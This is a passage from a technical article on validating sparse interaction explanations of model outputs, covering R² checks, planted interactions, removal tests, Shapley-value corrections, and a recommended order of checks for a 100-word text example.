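The next check is to refit the surrogate with increasing numbers of masks and plot R² on the same fresh test masks. For a function with only ten terms, the curve jumps to nearly 1 as soon as the method can find them. In the example with 100,000 triples, it stays at 0.70. Once the ten large terms are removed, the estimate of any remaining coefficient from m masks has a standard error of about √(0.3/m). About one of the 166,750 candidates of order three or less will exceed 4.5 standard errors by chance. A coefficient of 0.0017 would exceed that threshold only with about two million masks.

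A steady rise suggests too few masks, but a plateau is harder to interpret. If the missing 30% came from 300 terms of equal size instead, each coefficient would be 0.032, and the curve would still be flat up to a few thousand masks, then climb towards 1 at around 6,000. An analyst who stopped at 3,000 would wrongly conclude that the remainder was dense, when the problem was too few masks.

By the same calculation, a plateau after 5,000 masks rules out missing terms larger than about 0.035. A term of that size explains 0.12% of the variance, so the unexplained 30% must come from at least 250 terms.

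This holds only for terms the method can represent. The R² of a surrogate without interactions levels off whenever interactions matter, and the R² of SPEX can level off because some large terms involve six or more features. R² may also level off because it has reached the noise ceiling, the highest value that random variation in the outputs allows.

### Lists from two independent sets of masks

An analyst can also run the method on two separate sets of masks and compare the lists. This check shows how far down a list the terms are real, but it does not detect a dense remainder. In the example, both runs return the same ten terms, so the overlap is 100% even though they leave 30% of the variance unexplained. If the analyst asked for 50 terms from each set of 5,000 masks, the other 40 would be whichever small coefficients noise had inflated most. Almost none of those would recur, and the overlap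 would fall to about 20%.

Two runs can also agree because they share the method's limitations. Boosted trees that cannot find a pure parity will miss it in both runs, and any bias in how they choose splits will recur.

Kim and colleagues make a stricter comparison by checking whether the pairs of columns that their method, ORACLE, ranks highest in one network are also strong in a second, separately trained network. On a table of aircraft-wing noise, the ranking scored 0.96 out of 1. But this table has five input columns, which form only ten pairs, and the score covers the top five pairs. If all ten pairs were equally strong, every ranking would get a perfect score, so a high score is little evidence of sparsity.

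The same experiment shows that a method can rank pairs accurately and still describe their interactions poorly. Kim and colleagues also compared the regions where ORACLE found the strongest interactions with the true ones, defining each region as the top tenth of the cells in a pair's table of effects. ORACLE's regions and the true ones shared only 20% of their combined area, although its ranking of the pairs scored 0.91.

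### Variance left in the bins

SPEX users can estimate the variance their explanation misses from data they already have. After the last subtraction, the bins contain only what the listed terms leave out, and the sum of the bins' average squares estimates the variance of that remainder. If the function has only ten terms, the sum is close to the noise level. In the example with mixed signs, it is about 0.30.

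The way the leftover variance is spread across the bins helps to identify its source. A hundred thousand triples put about 390 terms in each bin, so every bin keeps roughly the same leftover variance, 0.0012. If SPEX had instead failed to decode ten large coefficients, perhaps because each involves six features, about ten bins would hold 0.03 each and the others almost nothing. A better decoder could recover those ten coefficients, but no decoder would produce a short list from the hundred thousand triples.

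### Planted interactions

An analyst can measure what a method misses by adding a known interaction to the model's outputs. To add an interaction of size 0.1 among four chosen words, the analyst adds 0.1 to the output for every mask that keeps an even number of those words and subtracts 0.1 for all other masks. This changes only one Fourier coefficient and requires no new model calls. Repeating the test with different words and sizes shows how large an interaction must be for the method to find it.

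In the example with mixed signs, the triples in a bin typically add up to 0.034. SPEX's correlation threshold of 0.9 would therefore rule out most planted terms smaller than about 0.07. A report on this text could state that SPEX may have missed interactions that each explain up to 0.5% of the variance.

Testing the method on a function known to be dense is equally useful. The analyst builds the function from the ten reported terms and 100,000 random three-feature interactions, scales it to match the variance of the model's outputs, and runs the whole method on it. If the resulting list and R² are similar to those from the real model, the list does not show that the model is sparse.

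A planted function is a weak test if the method is guaranteed to recover it. One of Kim and colleagues' tests of ORACLE uses a function of five on-off factors with only single effects and pairs, which are also the only terms in ORACLE's surrogate. They prove that ORACLE recovers such a function exactly if the network has learned it on all 32 combinations. The test therefore confirms that the software works, but not that the method can recover other kinds of function. Butler and colleagues used a harder test, a function with only ten five-way terms, and it exposed a weakness of boosted trees.

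A related approach uses interactions found in data instead of planted ones. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) presents an exact explanation algorithm that is practical only if the interacting features form small groups. Its main experiments build small groups into the models. To test whether such groups also arise without being imposed, it ran the SIAN search on diabetes and heart disease tables, which have 8 and 13 features, and found groups of three or four. SIAN keeps only the strongest interactions, so the groups are small partly because of its cut-off. Comparing the sparse model's accuracy with the original network's shows whether the cut-off removed anything useful.

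### A second mask value and a second basis

An analyst can test how much the list of terms depends on the way words are removed by repeating the analysis with a different method, such as deleting words instead of replacing them with a mask token. If both versions give mostly the same terms and a similar R², the explanation is more likely to reflect how the model combines the words. If the lists differ, both may still be correct, because each describes the model's response to a different edit. The analyst should then state which edit was used and not present the terms as properties of the text.

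Changing the basis requires no model calls, but the comparison has to use lists of equal length. Regressions that include every term up to a given order fit equally well in the AND and Fourier bases, whereas short lists can differ. If ten AND terms reach an R² of 0.95 where ten Fourier terms reach 0.70, the part the Fourier terms missed was dense only in the Fourier basis. If both reach only about 0.70, neither basis gives a short description.

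The AND terms need a new fit rather than a conversion from the finished Fourier list, because every triple missing from that list also changes the Möbius coefficients of its words. In the example, each word belongs to about 3,000 missing triples, so its converted coefficient is off by about 0.19 if the triples' coefficients have mixed signs and by 10.4 if they all have the same sign.

### Removing the features named

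Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both use the removal test, but interactions make it hard to find the features whose removal should change the output most. Butler and colleagues rewrite the surrogate as a sum of AND terms and give each term an on-off variable, constrained to be on exactly when all of the term's features are kept. A standard integer-programming solver then finds the best set of features to remove.

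One way to score a sparse explanation is to remove features and divide the size of the resulting change in the model's output by the size of the original output. This score is useful for comparing methods on one text. However, a logit has no natural zero, so the score becomes very large when the original logit is close to 0. The score also doesn't measure whether the surrogate predicted the change correctly. An analyst should compare the predicted change with the actual one, and remove the same number of random features as a control.

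Suppose all ten terms in the example raise the output on the full text. Removing the five single words and one word from each pair reverses every term, so the surrogate predicts a drop of 5.3. If the triples have mixed signs, the actual drop is 5.3, give or take 0.5. In that case, removing the words confirms that the ten terms matter, even though the list omits 30% of the variance. If the triples' signs are aligned instead, the output drops by 91.

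A single pair takes only four model calls to check:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})-v(N\setminus\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{i,j\}),$$

where N is the full text. For each pair in the list, the surrogate predicts 4 × 0.26, or 1.06. About 60 of the missing triples contain both words. They change the result by around 0.05 if their signs are mixed, but raise it to about 1.5 if their signs agree.

### What missing terms do to Shapley values

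Many users want one score per feature, and computing Shapley values from a short Fourier list is easy:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

The five pairs have even order and contribute nothing. The five single words each get a score of 0.53, and the other 95 words get exactly zero.

The missing triples change all these scores. Each word belongs to about 3,000 triples, and each triple raises or lowers the word's score by 2 × 0.0017/3. If the signs are mixed, the typical error is 0.06, which is small compared with 0.53. But the surrogate gives 95 words a score of zero, and their true scores total about 4.8 in absolute value, compared with 2.6 for the five named words. If the signs are aligned, every word's score is too low by 3.5.

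You can't detect this kind of error from R². If the missing 30% of the variance came from four-way instead of three-way interactions, R² would still be 0.70, but every Shapley value would be exactly right.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct the error without assuming sparsity, in the same way that ProxySHAP corrects its interactions:

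$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v).$$

The last term is the distortion, and one can estimate it from the surrogate's errors on new masks. Suppose each new mask keeps s of the n words, with s drawn uniformly from 0 to n. For each word, one multiplies the error on each mask by (n + 1)/s if the mask keeps the word and by −(n + 1)/(n − s) if it does not, then averages the results over all masks. In the example with mixed signs, 10,000 masks are enough to estimate the distortion of each score to within about 0.02. Computing the sum of all the distortions takes only two calls to the model, because the sum equals the surrogate's error on the full text minus its error on the fully masked text.

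The correction has to use masks that the surrogate was not trained on. Boosted trees fit their training masks closely, so their errors on those masks are too small, and a correction based on those errors leaves the scores too close to the surrogate's. Witter and colleagues split the masks into parts and correct each surrogate on the part it was not trained on, which makes the estimate unbiased.

In the benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues, such a correction reduced the mean squared error of Shapley values from boosted trees on all eight test functions. With about 100 masks per feature, the error fell by factors of 1.4 to 12, the most for the DistilBERT sentiment model. The benchmark also tested FourierSHAP, which computes Shapley values from a sparse Fourier surrogate without a correction. Its error was between about 90 and 2,400 times that of a regression with no interactions. Some of this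 may be due to how FourierSHAP fits its terms, but a sparse surrogate clearly can make single-feature scores much worse.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that cost little and can rule out an explanation at once. For the 100-word text, the order could be:

1. Choose the features, mask value and output score before seeing any results, and decide whether the explanation is meant for the full text, for small edits or for heavily masked text.
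2. Run 200 masks twice to find the noise ceiling (400 calls).
3. Compare the surrogate with the model on the full and fully masked texts (2 calls). If the error on the full text is large compared with the difference between the two outputs, the list does not explain the full text.
4. Measure R² and the typical error on 1,000 fresh masks at each of 50%, 80% and 95% retention (3,000 calls), and plot the errors against the number of words kept.
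5. Refit with a quarter and with half of the masks, compare the lists from the two halves, and drop the terms that appear in only one (no new calls).
6. Plant interactions of several sizes and one dense function, and for SPEX add up the variance left in the bins (no new calls).
7. Fit an equally short list in a second basis (no new calls).
8. Remove the named features and test the strongest pairs directly (a few dozen calls).
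9. Repeat the analysis with a second mask value, which roughly doubles the cost.

The first eight steps take about 3,500 calls, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at this length. If the user needs Shapley values, the correction requires additional masks of all sizes.

An average order or an effective number of coefficients can help to interpret a failure, but neither shows whether a particular list is accurate.

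Many thresholds in this literature are conventions, including SPEX's correlation of 0.9, the 5% cut-off for salient interactions, the R² of 0.9 that Butler and colleagues required before studying hierarchy, Kim and colleagues' top five pairs and top tenth of cells, and OddSHAP's ten masks per fitted term. The retention rates of 80% and 95% are also arbitrary, so a user who cares about single-word edits should test those edits directly.

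How high R² needs to be depends on what the explanation is for. If the logit has a standard deviation of 2 across masks, an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 0.63, which can move a probability from 50% to 65%. An error this large may be fine for finding the important sentences in a review but not for predicting whether an edit will reverse a decision.

### When a check fails

If R² is still rising, more masks may be enough. If it has levelled off, the analyst can try another basis or coarser features. Grouping the 100 words into ten sentences leaves 1,024 masks, few enough to run all of them and compute every coefficient exactly. This requires no sparsity assumption, but it doesn't measure interactions within a sentence, and the list may still be long.

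Several estimators of single-feature Shapley values approach the true values as the number of masks grows, whether or not the interactions are sparse. Permutation sampling adds features one at a time in random order and averages the changes. KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression with one coefficient per feature. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds chosen interactions to that regression, and its estimates still approach the true values if those interactions are the wrong ones. Witter and colleagues note that ProxySPEX was more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to about five masks per feature, and less accurate with more.

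A sparse list that fails as an explanation can still reduce the number of masks these estimates need. In Witter and colleagues' method, the estimate's variance depends on the surrogate's squared errors rather than on the squared outputs. If the ten terms account for 70% of the variance, as in the example with mixed signs, the same precision takes roughly 30% as many masks. But the method still produces one score per feature, which hides interactions such as "never fails".

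If the user needs the interactions themselves, the analyst can still publish the list and state what it leaves out. For the example with mixed signs, the analyst could report that ten terms explain 70% of the variance over half-masked texts, that the other 30% comes from at least 250 smaller terms, and that the formula differs from the model's output on the full text by about 0.5.
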